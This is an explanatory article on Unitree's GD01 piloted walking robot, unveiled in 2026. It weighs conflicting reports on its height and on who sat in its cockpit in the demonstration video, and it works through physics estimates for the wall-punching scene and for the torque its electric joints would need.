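# The Unitree GD01, a piloted walking robot unveiled in May 2026

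## What Unitree announced on 12 May 2026

The GD01 is a red walking robot, about 2.7 metres tall, with a seat for one person in its torso. Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, unveiled it on 12 May 2026. The robot can walk upright on two legs, or tip its torso back and walk on its arms and legs. Unitree calls it a mecha, a term from Japanese comics and animation for a large, usually human-shaped machine that a person drives from inside.

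Unitree announced the GD01 on Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a film of about one minute (the May video). CnTechPost's *Unitree unveils world's first mass-produced manned mecha GD01* notes that the company disclosed no further details. In the English version of the announcement, a few lines posted on X that ForkLog reproduces in full, Unitree calls the GD01 "the world's first production-ready manned mecha" and a "civilian vehicle", says it can transform, and gives a starting price and a weight of about 500 kg "with you inside". The company ends by asking everyone to use the robot "in a Friendly and Safe manner". A reporter checked whether the announcement was a joke, and Unitree confirmed that it was selling a real product, according to WIRED's *If You Have $650,000 and Don’t Buy This Giant Mecha Robot*.

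Unitree calls the GD01 "production-ready", meaning that the company says it can manufacture the design for sale. The Chinese post seems to make a stronger claim. CnTechPost and Gasgoo, in *Unitree Robotics Launches GD01 Manned Transforming Mecha, Starting from 3.9 Million Yuan*, both translate its description as "mass-produced", which in English suggests that a factory is already making copies. Part of the difference may come from translation, since the Chinese word *liangchan* can describe a model meant for volume production as well as one already in it.

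"Manned" also means only that a person is on board, not necessarily that the person steers. A notice from Unitree (2026) on a Zhejiang government website uses the phrase "a rider inside", which is no more specific. A few days later, *从机甲量产到AI适配 人形机器人商业化提速* (吴 and 张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Information Daily*, reported that, according to Unitree, a driver in a half-open cockpit operates the machine with a joystick. The distinction matters because reports conflict on whether the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, was driving when the robot walked and broke a wall in the May video.

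The word "civilian" and the plea for safety are both close to stock phrases. On its website, Unitree also describes its much smaller G1 robot as "a civilian robot" and asks users to refrain from dangerous modifications and hazardous use. Christian, in *Unitree Shows Off Fully Functional Mecha Suit*, quotes the same request from the GD01 launch. Because Unitree already attaches this request to the 35 kg G1, repeating it for the 500 kg GD01 does not amount to assessing the larger robot's particular dangers, although Weatherbed (2026), in *Unitree will sell you a massive ‘transformable mecha’ for $650,000*, took it as a sign of how serious the launch was.

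The term "vehicle" is new, and its meaning has changed since May. That month, *Unitree Robotics debuts world's first mass-produced robot GD01* (Cheng, 2026) described a machine that walks city streets on two legs and switches to four for stairs and slopes. By September, Wang was calling it the off-road vehicle among robots, meant for rough outdoor ground and not for city interiors, according to 快科技's *王兴兴回应造390万载人机甲* (2026).

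### Unitree and the origin of the idea

Wang studied mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering and electronics, at a university in Hangzhou. In his first year he built a small two-legged robot for less than $30, according to 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技CEO王兴兴与载人机甲GD01登《时代》封面* (2026). As a master's student he developed XDog, a four-legged robot, using electric motors because they cost less. XDog won second prize in a national start-up competition. He worked briefly at the drone maker DJI, then founded Unitree in 2016, at 26, with 2 million yuan from an early investor.

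Unitree made robot dogs before it made humanoids, which are robots with roughly the human layout of a torso, two legs and two arms. TechNode's *Beyond mobility* (2026) follows the company's products from the Go series of consumer robot dogs to the G1 and the H-series humanoids. The G1, which is useful for comparison with the GD01, came out in May 2024, stands about 132 cm tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree*. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, more than any other manufacturer, as Farrant (2026) reports in *China’s Unitree unveils a rideable, wall-smashing robot straight out of science fiction*. Its shares began trading in Shanghai in August 2026, as Pearl (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Maker Unitree Pops an Outrageous 629% in Trading Debut*.

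Before the GD01, Unitree had ten years' experience building legged robots driven by electric motors, but no experience building ones that carry people.

Wang explained where the idea came from in his first interview with international media, for the TIME cover story *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026). He had gone straight to his laboratory after attending a UFC mixed martial arts fight. He first thought of making a bigger robot for boxing competitions, then of making one even bigger so that it could carry a person inside. He also said that the team "drew some references" from a similar robot in James Cameron's science fiction film *Avatar*, where soldiers drive walking machines from a cabin in the chest.

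The founder told this anecdote two months after the launch, to a magazine that was putting him and the machine on its cover. But it fits what Unitree chose to film, since the idea grew out of boxing and the footage shows the robot punching a wall. In his account, the size came first and the passenger second, and he mentions no customer or task. Hu (2026), *China’s Unitree Debuts World's First Pilotable ‘Mech’ Humanoid for USD574,200*, reports a more commercial motive from Zhao Nan, an early investor in Unitree, who thought the company wanted an eye-catching way to show off its sensors, controllers and engineering. Both accounts can be true, and Zhao's doesn't start from a practical need for the robot either.

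### The published figures

Only the weight and the price come directly from the announcement. 吴 and 张 reported several other company claims six days after the launch. Live Science's *China's real-life 'transformer' mech is a giant humanoid robot* gives the fullest description of the frame's materials but does not attribute it to anyone.

| Item | Published figure or description | Whose statement |
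|---|---|---|
| Weight | About 500 kg with one person inside | Company, in the announcement |
| Starting price | 3.9 million yuan on Weibo, $650,000 on X | Company, in the announcement |
| Cockpit | Half-open, one driver, joystick | Company, through 吴 and 张 |
| Change between two and four legs | Within several seconds | Company, through 吴 and 张 |
| Motors | Electric servo motors of Unitree's own design | Company, through 吴 and 张 |
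| Frame | High-strength alloy | Company, through 吴 and 张 |
| Frame, in more detail | Titanium alloy and aluminium, with a carbon-fibre shell | Reporter, Live Science |
| Height | 2.7, 2.8, about 3 or 3.4 m | Reporters; Live Science attributes its 3 m to the company |

Unitree's figure of 500 kg includes the occupant, so with a 75 kg person in the seat, the machine itself would weigh about 425 kg. Campbell and TechNode both write simply that it weighs half a ton. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes, but adding a passenger's weight to the 500 kg would count the passenger twice.

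### The disputed height

Unitree's posts don't give the GD01's height, and press figures range from 2.7 m to about 3.4 m. Hu gives 2.7 m, as does Newsgd's *Science fiction becomes reality*, a reprint of a Global Times article. Farrant gives roughly 2.8 m. Live Science gives "nearly 10 feet (3 meters)" and attributes the figure to Unitree's representatives. 东方财富网's *售价390万元起 宇树科技变形机甲亮相* (2026) also gave about 3 m when the GD01 was shown at a trade fair in Hangzhou in September. Heise online's *Unitree shows the more than 3 m tall mecha-like humanoid robot GD01* gives about 3.4 m, and Notebookcheck's *What Unitree’s 11-foot manned mecha robot can do* gives roughly the same height, 11 feet.

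One report has a ratio in place of a length. According to Machine Herald's *Unitree Debuts the GD01, a Giant Transformable Mecha Robot* (2026), the machine stands about 1.6 times as tall as an average adult. For an adult of 1.70 m the sum is

1.6 × 1.70 m = 2.72 m.

An average adult height of 1.65 m would give 2.64 m, and 1.75 m would give 2.80 m, so the assumed height makes little difference. To reach 3.4 m, the average adult would have to be over 2.1 m tall. The ratio therefore supports the two lower figures and rules out the highest, but it is weak evidence. Machine Herald publishes machine-written summaries and credits the ratio to another outlet, Interesting Engineering. The item also already has two corrections for misattributed quotations.

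Campbell's article provides better support. It gives 9 feet (2.74 m), and Wang showed TIME the actual machine for it. Later reports by 凤凰网科技, TechNode and 快科技 also give "nearly 2.7 m", but they should not count as separate confirmations because they all use the number while describing the same TIME cover in almost the same words. The May reports by Hu and the Global Times do add support, since they came out two months before the cover.

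It is unclear where the larger height figures came from. Someone could have converted 2.8 m to 9.2 feet, rounded that up to "nearly 10 feet", and converted it back to 3 m. The 3.4 m figure may be an estimate from a picture. Unitree released an image of Wang standing beside the GD01 and two of the company's smaller humanoids, and a reader who knows Wang's height can use it to estimate the robot's. But if the robot stood a fifth nearer to the camera than Wang did, it would look a quarter taller, and a height of 2.7 m would be estimated as 3.4 m. Estimates also depend on posture, because the robot is shorter when its knees are bent. About 2.7 m remains the best-supported figure, and an official drawing would settle the question.

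### What Unitree has not published

No such drawing is in circulation. Farrant lists battery life, maximum speed, payload and operating time as undisclosed, and Machine Herald adds the sensors and long-term reliability. The announcement also omits the number of joints and the torque of each, which matter to an engineer.

This is unusual for Unitree. Its *End-to-End Platform* page for another robot, the G1-D, gives the overall dimensions to the millimetre and the weight of each version with its battery. The GD01 was not on the company's website when heise online covered the launch. Unitree may have published a specification sheet since, but press coverage from July to September 2026 cites none and still repeats the height, the half-ton weight and the price. The specifications may be missing because the design is not final. Wang said in May that Unitree was still developing and improving the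 machine, according to 吴 and 张.

The missing joint figures would show what the robot can physically do. A joint actuator is the motor, gearbox and electronics that move one joint, such as a knee or an elbow. Its strength is measured as torque, or turning force, in newton-metres (N·m). Torque is the force multiplied by its distance from the joint, measured at right angles to the force. Dezeen reports that Unitree puts the G1's maximum joint torque at 120 N·m. Gravity pulls on each kilogram with about 9.8 newtons, so this actuator could just hold 12 kg at the end of a weightless arm one metre long, or 6 kg at two metres. Longer limbs need more torque to hold the same load, and the GD01's limbs are very long.

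The number of joints determines how many separate ways the robot's body can bend, and so how freely it can place a foot or shift its torso. The G1 has between 23 and 43 joints, depending on the version. People outside the company can only count the GD01's joints from the May video.

Whether a walking machine stays upright depends on where its weight lies in relation to its feet, as well as on its strength. A body's centre of mass is the point at which its whole weight can be treated as acting. Its support area is the patch of ground enclosed by its feet, or by whichever limbs are touching down. A body at rest stays up as long as its centre of mass is above its support area. When a robot stands on two feet, that area is the two soles and the strip of ground between them, and in the middle of a step it shrinks to a single sole. On four limbs the area is much larger, and a torso that has tipped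 back usually rides lower, so the machine is harder to knock over.

A table meets this condition without any control. A robot walking at any speed on two legs generally does not, because its centre of mass keeps moving ahead of the foot on the ground, and the next foot has to land in time to catch it. Engineers call such a machine dynamically stable, meaning that only continuous active control keeps it upright, and it falls when the power fails. People walk in much the same way. Unitree claims to have achieved dynamic balance control for a machine of the 500 kg class, according to 吴 and 张. Their report gives no figure for how hard a push the GD01 can take or how steep a slope it can climb.

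## What the demonstration video shows

No specification sheet is available, so the May video is the main public evidence of what the GD01 can do. The video lasts about a minute and shows, in separate scenes, Wang climbing into the seat and the robot walking with a figure on board, moving with an empty cockpit, knocking down a wall, and dropping onto four limbs. Because the seat is occupied in some scenes and empty in others, Wang's presence in one scene doesn't establish who, if anyone, was aboard in another.

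Accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Notebookcheck puts Wang's climb at the beginning, while Live Science says the first shots show the robot under remote control with nobody aboard. Both can be right if the film opens on the empty machine and Wang appears a few seconds later. Yanko Design, a design magazine, places the wall scene before the change to four limbs.

### Who is in the seat, shot by shot

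The video clearly shows Wang climbing into the cockpit, with his face visible. There is no ladder or step, so he has to scale the robot's leg, which Live Science calls awkward. The cockpit has a racing-style seat with belts, inside a cage of metal tubes. Euronews' *China’s Unitree unveils transformable humanoid ‘mecha’ robot with cockpit* (2026) describes Wang climbing in "before the machine walked, transformed and performed movement", which leaves open who was aboard during those movements.

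In the walking scenes, a figure in a racing suit and helmet sits in the seat. heise online identifies it without reservation as a dummy, both in its article and in the caption to a still from the film. Other reporters say it is Wang at the controls. Bild's *Unitree Launches the GD01 Pilotable Mecha Suit* describes him driving down a city street "peering into second-floor windows". Assuming a storey height of 3 m and a sill 0.9 m above the floor, an American second-floor window starts 3.9 m above the street. That is higher than the GD01's tallest published height, so the description is at least partly embellished.

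Reports also differ on the ground in these scenes. Cheng writes that Wang drove across "mixed terrain", whereas heise online reported seeing the robot walk only on flat surfaces. Cheng doesn't describe a shot of the robot climbing stairs or a slope. According to the same article, the footage runs in real time. This helps viewers judge how fast the robot walks, but real-time footage can still cut from one occupant to another.

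Besides the opening that Live Science describes, Weatherbed of The Verge noticed clips in which the GD01 performs tasks with an empty cockpit. These clips show that the robot can move without anyone steering from the seat, so a figure in the seat is no evidence that the figure is steering. They don't show how the robot is controlled when the cockpit is empty. It would look the same on film whether an operator was using a handset off camera or the robot was following a movement sequence that engineers had programmed in advance.

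Most published accounts of the wall scene describe the punch but not who was in the seat. Inside Telecom's *Musk’s Really Impressed by China’s Wall Smashing Pacific Rim Robot* is the exception. It describes Wang, the company's founder, climbing in, moving the machine forward and breaking through the wall with a single punch. It presents this as one continuous event in Hangzhou, although the film consists of separate shots. The article is weak evidence that Wang was in the seat when the blocks fell, and it remains unclear whether he was.

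After the wall, the robot changes to its four-legged mode. Stuff, a South African technology site, reports that Unitree filmed this gait without a human shape in the cabin. An empty seat would make sense, since the seat doesn't turn with the torso and, as Weatherbed points out, a passenger would face the sky. Notebookcheck says the robot drops onto its back whenever it risks losing its balance. The video can't confirm this, because it shows a deliberate change of posture and nobody is reported to have pushed or tripped the robot in it.

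### Did Wang drive it?

The accounts fall into two groups, with a few that commit themselves to neither.

| Account | In the seat while the robot moves | Who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng, China Daily | Wang | Wang |
| Hu, Yicai | Wang | Wang, from the cockpit |
| Bild | Wang | Wang |
| Inside Telecom | Wang, also at the wall | Wang |
| ForkLog | Wang | Not stated |
| Euronews | Not stated once he has climbed in | Not stated |
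| heise online | Dummy in racing suit and helmet | Remote control |
| Stuff | What looks like a dummy; nobody on all fours | Apparently someone outside |
| Notebookcheck | Apparently a dummy | Not stated |
| Weatherbed, The Verge | Probably a dummy; nobody in some clips | Unclear |
| Live Science | Nobody in the initial shots | Remote control in those shots |

The number of sources saying that Wang drove the robot doesn't settle whether he did, because nearly all the sources in the table rely on the same minute of footage. Cheng writes that Wang "was seen" driving, and Hu writes that the video shows him operating the robot. Both cite only the footage for this, and neither quotes Wang or an eyewitness, although two Chinese business reporters might well have better access to the company than a technology site in Germany or South Africa.

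Stuff and heise online give reasons for thinking the figure in the cockpit is a dummy. Stuff notes that the figure moves very little compared with the man who squeezes into the cockpit in the previous segment, and that the video never shows the control system close up. heise online reports that the cockpit has no controls at this stage. It infers that the space in the torso is probably meant for cargo, and that Unitree put a human figure there to make the robot look more like a mecha.

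That last inference is too strong, because Unitree's own post lists the weight "with you inside". Some of the visual clues are also weaker than they look. A driver strapped tightly into a racing seat doesn't move much, a joystick needs only small hand movements, and a cautious company would dress a real test driver in a helmet and suit. But the helmet also hides the face, so nobody can recognise Wang in those scenes. The case that he was driving depends on the viewer connecting the climb with the walk that follows.

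The missing controls are harder to explain away. The joystick that 吴 and 张 report comes from Unitree's description of the product, as does the claim of real-time integrated control of human and machine. Neither detail shows how Unitree made the film. It's quite possible that Unitree filmed a prototype without a working joystick and intends to sell a version that has one. Wang could also have ridden along in a take while someone outside steered, in which case ForkLog would be right that he was inside and heise online would be right that the robot was remotely controlled.

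From the footage alone, a dummy seems the more likely occupant in the walking scenes. The change of clothing between the climb and the walk, the occupant's stillness and the shots of an empty cockpit all suggest this, and nothing specific in the film suggests that Wang is at the controls. But the film is heavily cut, and one uninterrupted shot of a recognisable person climbing in, moving the joystick and walking the robot away would overturn this conclusion.

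heise online wonders whether nobody at Unitree dared to ride or whether insurance stood in the way. A dummy would be ordinary practice for an early test of a machine that can fall over with a person in it, and it needn't make the walking scenes worthless. What matters then is its weight. A crash-test dummy can weigh as much as an adult, and a robot that walks with one has carried a realistic load. A shop-window mannequin weighs a small fraction of that, and would mainly supply the look.

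The short public texts from Unitree don't name a driver, and the company's confirmation to WIRED concerned the product and not the film.

### Later films and public appearances

If people had been riding the GD01 regularly since May, the summer offered several chances to show it. TIME photographed the robot in Hangzhou on 18 June. Campbell writes that the GD01 "can transport a pilot in its torso-mounted cockpit". The description of TIME's ten-minute film *The 9-Foot-Tall AI Humanoid Robot*, which came out on 14 August, repeats the sentence. It describes what the robot can do but doesn't report that anyone rode it, and "transport" could also apply to a passenger who didn't touch the controls.

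The GD01 had its first public exhibition in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *AI机器人上新！你的人形机甲、半人马“同事”即将上岗* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News, covers the exhibition under a heading about a brick wall knocked down with one punch. The report lists the robot's two walking modes and possible uses, but does not describe anyone riding in it.

A month later the GD01 was in Beijing for the World Robot Conference. *WRC2026探馆｜宇树科技AI集群全自主演示展现具身智能新突破，拓展机器人应用新场景* (李, 2026) describes Unitree's smaller G1 humanoids dancing in formation with four-legged robots, along with fighting and table tennis, but reports only what staff on the stand said about the GD01. In September the GD01 stood in the theme hall of a trade fair in Hangzhou, where visitors asked about the price, according to 大河报's *王兴兴回应售价390万元载人机甲* (2026). Neither article mentions a ride.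 A crowded hall is a poor place to walk a half-ton robot, with or without a driver, so the absence of a ride at these events is only weak evidence that the cockpit doesn't work.

In the version of his Beijing conference speech in 电子产品世界's *从展品走向产品，王兴兴预判人形机器人的下一个十年* (2026), Wang discusses the robot's weight, its uses and the greater stability of its four-legged mode, but does not say who drove it in May. He gives its height as more than 3 m, and the staff who spoke to 李 said about 3 m. Both figures are higher than the 2.7 m in TIME, so the robot's exact height is uncertain.

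### What kind of wall it was

Reporters agree that the GD01 knocks down a wall but describe the material differently. Futurism and Yanko Design call it brick, while Weatherbed and Live Science write of cinder blocks, which are large, light building blocks, usually hollow. Whether anything held the blocks together matters more. Stuff calls them "uncemented", Bild thought the wall seemed to lack mortar, and Notebookcheck describes stacked concrete blocks. The blocks were therefore probably loose, although this conclusion rests on what viewers could see, not on a statement from Unitree.

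The reports don't give the wall's dimensions, so any calculation has to assume them. Take a wall 2 m wide, 2 m high and 0.2 m thick, made of hollow blocks that average 1,300 kg per cubic metre, counting the cavities. Its mass is

2 × 2 × 0.2 × 1,300 = 1,040 kg,

about twice that of the GD01 with a person inside. Gravity pulls it down with about 10.2 kilonewtons (kN), where one kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg.

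Knocking over a wall takes much less force than lifting it. If the wall behaves as one rigid piece, a push near the top makes it pivot on its far bottom edge. The push has a long lever, its height above the ground. The wall's weight has a short one, half the thickness, or 0.1 m. For a push at a height of 1.5 m, the wall starts to tip when

force × 1.5 m = 10.2 kN × 0.1 m,

which gives 0.68 kN. That is about the weight of a 70 kg person. Two 75 kg adults could manage it by leaning on the wall, if each placed the feet 0.8 m behind their own centre of mass: each would then push with about 0.39 kN.

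Mortar changes the result considerably. Before the wall can pivot, the push has to tear open the lowest joint on the near side. Suppose the mortar sticks to the blocks with a strength of 0.2 megapascals (MPa), or 200 kN per square metre. The wall's weight presses the joint together with another 25 kN per square metre, and the push has to overcome both. For a solid rectangular joint, engineers multiply this total by the width times the square of the thickness, divided by six:

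225 × (2 × 0.2² ÷ 6) = 3.0 kN·m.

Dividing by the height of 1.5 m gives a push of 2.0 kN, three times the force needed for the loose wall. Masons often lay hollow blocks with mortar only along the two outer faces. If each strip of mortar is 3 cm wide, the same method gives about 1.7 kN. Once the joint cracks, only the wall's weight resists, so a push that strong topples it at once.

### How hard the robot can push

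A robot that pushes on a wall also pushes itself backwards. With its centre of mass 0.2 m in front of its heels, the 500 kg GD01 resists tipping with a turning force of 4.9 kN × 0.2 m, or 0.98 kN·m. At a height of 1.5 m, that balances a steady push of

0.98 ÷ 1.5 = 0.65 kN.

Any more force would lift the toes off the ground. Without a 75 kg occupant, the limit on the robot's force against the wall would be slightly lower, at about 0.56 kN.

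| Case, with the assumed dimensions | Steady horizontal force at 1.5 m |
|---|---|
| Robot with occupant starts to tip back | 0.65 kN |
| Loose wall starts to tip as one piece | 0.68 kN |
| Wall with mortar along the outer faces cracks | About 1.7 kN |
| Wall with fully mortared joints cracks | 2.0 kN |

The first two figures are so close that which is larger depends on the assumptions. If the blocks were 0.1 m thick, the wall would have half the weight and half the lever arm, and 0.17 kN would tip it. The robot could double its own limit to 1.3 kN by putting one foot further back or leaning in until its centre of mass is 0.4 m ahead of its rear heel. But if it leaned on the wall, it would pitch forward when the wall gave way. Even 1.3 kN is far less than the mortared wall requires. With these dimensions, a steady push from a standing GD01 could bring down the loose wall but probably not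 the mortared one.

The GD01 could also start taking a loose wall apart block by block without reaching its own tipping limit. The example wall has 50 blocks, each 40 cm long, 20 cm high and 20 cm thick, and weighing about 21 kg. To slide out a block 1.5 m up, with two more resting on it, the fist has to overcome the friction above and below. That takes about 0.6 kN with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a plausible value for concrete on concrete. A block in the top row takes only 0.12 kN.

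### Why a punch is different from a push

These limits apply to sustained force. A moving fist can briefly exceed them, just as a hammer can drive a nail that nobody could push in by hand. The robot builds up the fist's momentum gradually, and the impact transfers it in a much shorter time, so the force is greater.

If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 20 kg and reaches 3 m/s, its momentum is 60 newton-seconds (N·s). If the swing takes 0.3 seconds, the average backward force on the rest of the robot is only 0.2 kN, well under the tipping limit. If the fist then stops against the wall within 0.02 seconds, the average force on the blocks is 3 kN. Most of that force stops the arm and doesn't reach the feet. Even if the whole 60 N·s passed into the robot's 500 kg, the body's speed would change by only 0.12 m/s, which a slow step forward beforehand or a step back afterwards could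 absorb.

For those 0.02 seconds the force exceeds the 2 kN that would crack the mortared wall under a steady push. But a short blow is less effective than a steady push of the same force, because much of it goes into moving the blocks nearest the fist before the full load reaches the lowest joint. The blow could break a block or loosen a joint and leave the wall standing.

Toppling the whole wall in one piece takes little energy. Its centre of mass has to rise only 5 mm to pass over the far edge, which takes about 51 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift 5 kg by one metre. Delivering enough momentum is harder. A quick blow at a height of 1.5 m would need to deliver about 250 N·s to tip the 1,040 kg wall past that point, four times what the assumed fist carries. A 500 kg robot walking at 0.5 m/s has that much momentum, and could in principle tip the wall by walking into it and coming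 to a complete stop. The arm can also keep pushing after the first contact.

So if the wall in the film was anything like the example wall and fell to a single punch, either the blocks separated or the robot's weight was behind the fist. Stuff plays down the punch, suggesting that a well-thrown kettlebell could do the same if it hit the right spot. A 16 kg kettlebell thrown at 5 m/s carries 80 N·s, about a third of what would tip the example wall in one piece, so the comparison works only for a wall that breaks apart or a smaller one.

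### What the wall says about strength

Notebookcheck takes the ease with which the wall falls as a sign that the GD01 is quite powerful. The scene is weak evidence for that, even apart from the mortar, because the load on a joint depends on the position of the arm. If the fist pushes with 0.68 kN at a point 0.5 m below the shoulder, the shoulder has to supply

680 N × 0.5 m = 340 N·m,

nearly three times the maximum joint torque that Unitree gives for its small G1 humanoid. If the fist is level with the shoulder and the arm is straight, the force passes through the shoulder joint and requires almost no torque there. The frame and the robot's weight then do most of the work. And in a punch, much of the peak force comes from the moving arm's inertia, so it can't be read back as motor strength.

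Lifting would be a more demanding test. To hold one of the 21 kg blocks at the end of an arm stretched out 1.2 m, the shoulder would need to sustain about 250 N·m for the block alone, plus the torque needed to hold up the arm. The film does not show such a lift, and the hands on the robot in the film probably could not manage one, since heise online reports that they cannot grip.

The scene is better evidence of the robot's balance than of its punching strength. The fist meets resistance that disappears as the blocks fall, and the controller has to keep half a ton upright through both changes. A successful take shows that the GD01 can do this with a wall whose position the engineers knew in advance. It would take unedited footage to show how often the robot fell in rehearsal and whether it could cope with a wall that didn't give way. A force sensor behind the blocks would measure the punch's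 strength directly.

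## The frame, joints and motors

The GD01's size and weight are a better guide to the strength of its motors than the wall scene, because every joint has to support the load beyond it. Unitree has not published the joint torques, so the only evidence is reporters' descriptions and estimates based on the company's smaller robots.

Campbell, who saw the machine, describes the same titanium-alloy limbs and carbon-fibre casing as Live Science, with heavy-duty hinges connecting the two. Fast Company's *Unitree just brought the Transformer robot into real life* specifies that the aluminium in the skeleton is aerospace-grade, without giving a source. According to Unitree, the body of its 1.82 m humanoid, the H2, also combines aerospace-grade aluminium with titanium alloy. The company may well build both robots the same way, but a writer could also have carried the H2's description over to the GD01.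 The evidence for the titanium limbs is stronger than the evidence for the aluminium.

Titanium alloy suits a limb because it is about as strong as many good steels at a little over half the weight. It is no stiffer for its weight than steel or aluminium, so a limb has to be wider to bend less. It isn't clear whether the carbon-fibre shell carries any load or only covers the mechanism.

The cage around the seat looks much less refined. heise online reports that Unitree covered its metal pipes with cut bicycle tyres to protect people climbing in, and Notebookcheck also mentions the padding. Neither identifies the metal, but the choice of metal makes little difference to the total weight. If the cage contains 15 m of tube, 40 mm across with walls 2 mm thick, it weighs about 28 kg in steel or 10 kg in aluminium. The empty machine weighs about 425 kg, so most of that must be in the limbs, motors,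 gearboxes and battery.

The arms end in fists that cannot grip. Unitree could have fitted hands, since its May 2026 share prospectus lists dexterous hands among the components it has developed. A solid fist withstands punching better than fingers do. It can also be lighter, which matters at the end of a long arm. If the GD01 has the H2's proportions, its arm is about 1 m long from shoulder to wrist.

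### How an electric joint produces torque

The electronics in a joint actuator switch current from the battery through the motor's copper coils in sequence. This produces a rotating magnetic field, which pulls the permanent magnets on the rotor around with it. The torque is roughly proportional to the current. A sensor measures the joint's angle, and the electronics use this to correct the current many times a second. Engineers call a motor with this kind of feedback a servo motor.

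Motors like this work best when they spin fast and push lightly, whereas a knee has to turn slowly and push hard. A reduction gear trades one for the other. In a planetary gear, the motor turns a small central gear, which drives several others around the inside of a toothed ring. If the central gear has 18 teeth and the ring has 72, the ratio is

1 + 72 ÷ 18 = 5,

so the output turns at a fifth of the motor's speed with nearly five times its torque. Friction takes the rest.

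Designers can combine a small motor with a large gear reduction or a large motor with a small one. Industrial robot arms usually use the first approach, with ratios from 30:1 to 200:1. Unitree's smaller robots use the second, according to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), an analysis based on a full examination of the design and talks with component makers. Their actuators use planetary gears with ratios of at most about 20:1, an arrangement known as quasi-direct drive. These gears pass on 95–98% of the motor's power, compared with 85–90% for strain-wave gears, the compact high-ratio type common in robot arms. An outside force can also push the joint backwards fairly easily, which lets a leg give a little when the foot lands.

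The disadvantage of lower gearing is heat. The motor needs more current to produce a given torque at the joint, and the heat in its coils grows with the square of the current. Doubling the motor's torque quadruples the heat. This heating occurs even when the joint is holding still, much as a person's thighs tire from standing with bent knees.

The GD01 may not use such low ratios. Unitree describes the H2's motors as high-speed with light rotors, and a faster motor generally needs a larger reduction to turn a joint at the same speed. The company may therefore already have moved to somewhat higher ratios in its larger machines.

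### Unitree's claims about its drive

The Next Web's *The company that outsells Tesla on humanoid robots* repeats Unitree's claim that it designed the GD01's electric motors itself, and describes them as high-torque. A machine-translated report on the July exhibition in Shanghai, carried by Webull (2026), mentions a "self-developed high-precision servo drive system". Staff at the September trade fair used nearly the same phrase in Chinese when speaking to 东方财富网's source. The repetition suggests that these reports draw on the same company text, so they count as one statement by Unitree rather than several confirmations.

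The statement is credible. According to the prospectus, Unitree designs and produces its own robot bodies, algorithms and core components, and its products include joint modules. A company has more to lose from a false claim in a prospectus than in a slogan. Still, "in-house" may not cover every gear and magnet. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Unitree as still bringing parts of its manufacturing in-house and drawing on a wide network of Chinese suppliers.

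The *Economic Information Daily* also reported claims that the electric drive costs over 80% less than a hydraulic one and that over 90% of the parts are local. Neither percentage appears in Unitree's launch announcement, so both can be traced only to the newspaper.

Knuhtsen and colleagues give a similar figure, writing that quasi-direct drives are up to 80% cheaper than strain-wave drives. Both types are electric, so the figure doesn't support the claim about hydraulics. It also can't be the source of that claim, because their analysis came out three weeks after the newspaper published it. A saving of 80% over hydraulics is plausible for a company that already makes thousands of electric actuators and would have to buy or develop every hydraulic part. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which hydraulic system Unitree had in mind and whether the comparison covers only the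 joints or also the pump and hoses.

The 90% could be a share of the number of parts or of their cost. It would be easy to reach by number, since screws and brackets count as much as processors. Reaching 90% of the cost would be harder but is still believable. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that actuators make up 50–70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and China has many suppliers of motors, gearboxes and batteries. Imported computer chips could then make up no more than 10% of the cost.

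### How hydraulic drive differs

A hydraulic machine has a central pump that puts oil under pressure. Valves let the oil into cylinders at the joints, where it pushes on pistons. The force is the pressure times the area of the piston, and this makes hydraulics very strong for their size. At 21 megapascals, a common working pressure, a piston 5 cm across pushes with about 41 kN. Acting on a lever of 8.5 cm, it gives a joint

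41 kN × 0.085 m = 3.5 kN·m,

or 3,500 N·m, nearly thirty times the maximum of the G1's strongest joint. A closed valve can also hold a load with almost no power, while an electric motor without a brake draws current the whole time.

Excavators use hydraulics for these reasons, as did Boston Dynamics' early humanoids and four-legged robots. But the pump has to maintain pressure even when the joints need little of it, the valves turn some of the energy into heat, and worn seals and hoses leak oil. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe hydraulic actuators as bulky, expensive and often hard to maintain. Boston Dynamics has since switched its Atlas humanoid to electric drive.

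Unitree has spent ten years working on electric legs, so it was almost certain to choose electric motors over hydraulics. The GD01's motors and gears therefore have to supply the torque that a hydraulic machine of its size would get from a fairly small cylinder.

### Scaling up the G1

The G1, at 1.32 m, about 35 kg and up to 120 N·m, offers a starting point for estimating that torque. A GD01 of 2.7 m is 2.05 times as tall. If it were simply an enlarged G1, every part would be 2.05 times as long, as wide and as deep, and its weight would be

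35 kg × 2.05³ ≈ 300 kg.

The weight on a joint grows with the third power of length and its distance from the joint with the first, so the torque grows with the fourth:

120 N·m × 2.05⁴ ≈ 2,100 N·m.

For the GD01's actual 500 kg, the torque becomes

120 N·m × (500 ÷ 35) × 2.05 ≈ 3,500 N·m.

This assumes that the GD01 needs as much strength in reserve as the G1 has, which differs between versions of the G1. Humanoid Hub's *Unitree G1* lists the 120 N·m for the knee of the research version and 90 N·m for the basic model, although both weigh about 35 kg according to *G1* (Kang, 2025). Starting from 90 N·m, the result for the GD01 is about 2,600 N·m.

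Scaling the G1's torque by weight and height to the size of Unitree's H2, which weighs 70 kg and stands 1.82 m tall, gives about 330 N·m. That is within about a tenth of the 360 N·m peak Unitree states for the H2's legs. However, this checks the method against only one robot from the same company, and the step from the H2 to the GD01 is much larger than the step from the G1 to the H2.

| Starting point | Weight assumed for the GD01 | Estimated peak leg torque |
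|---|---|---|
| G1 research version, same shape enlarged | 300 kg | 2,100 N·m |
| H2, same shape enlarged | 230 kg | 1,700 N·m |
| G1 basic version, actual weight | 500 kg | 2,600 N·m |
| G1 research version, actual weight | 500 kg | 3,500 N·m |
| H2, actual weight | 500 kg | 3,800 N·m |

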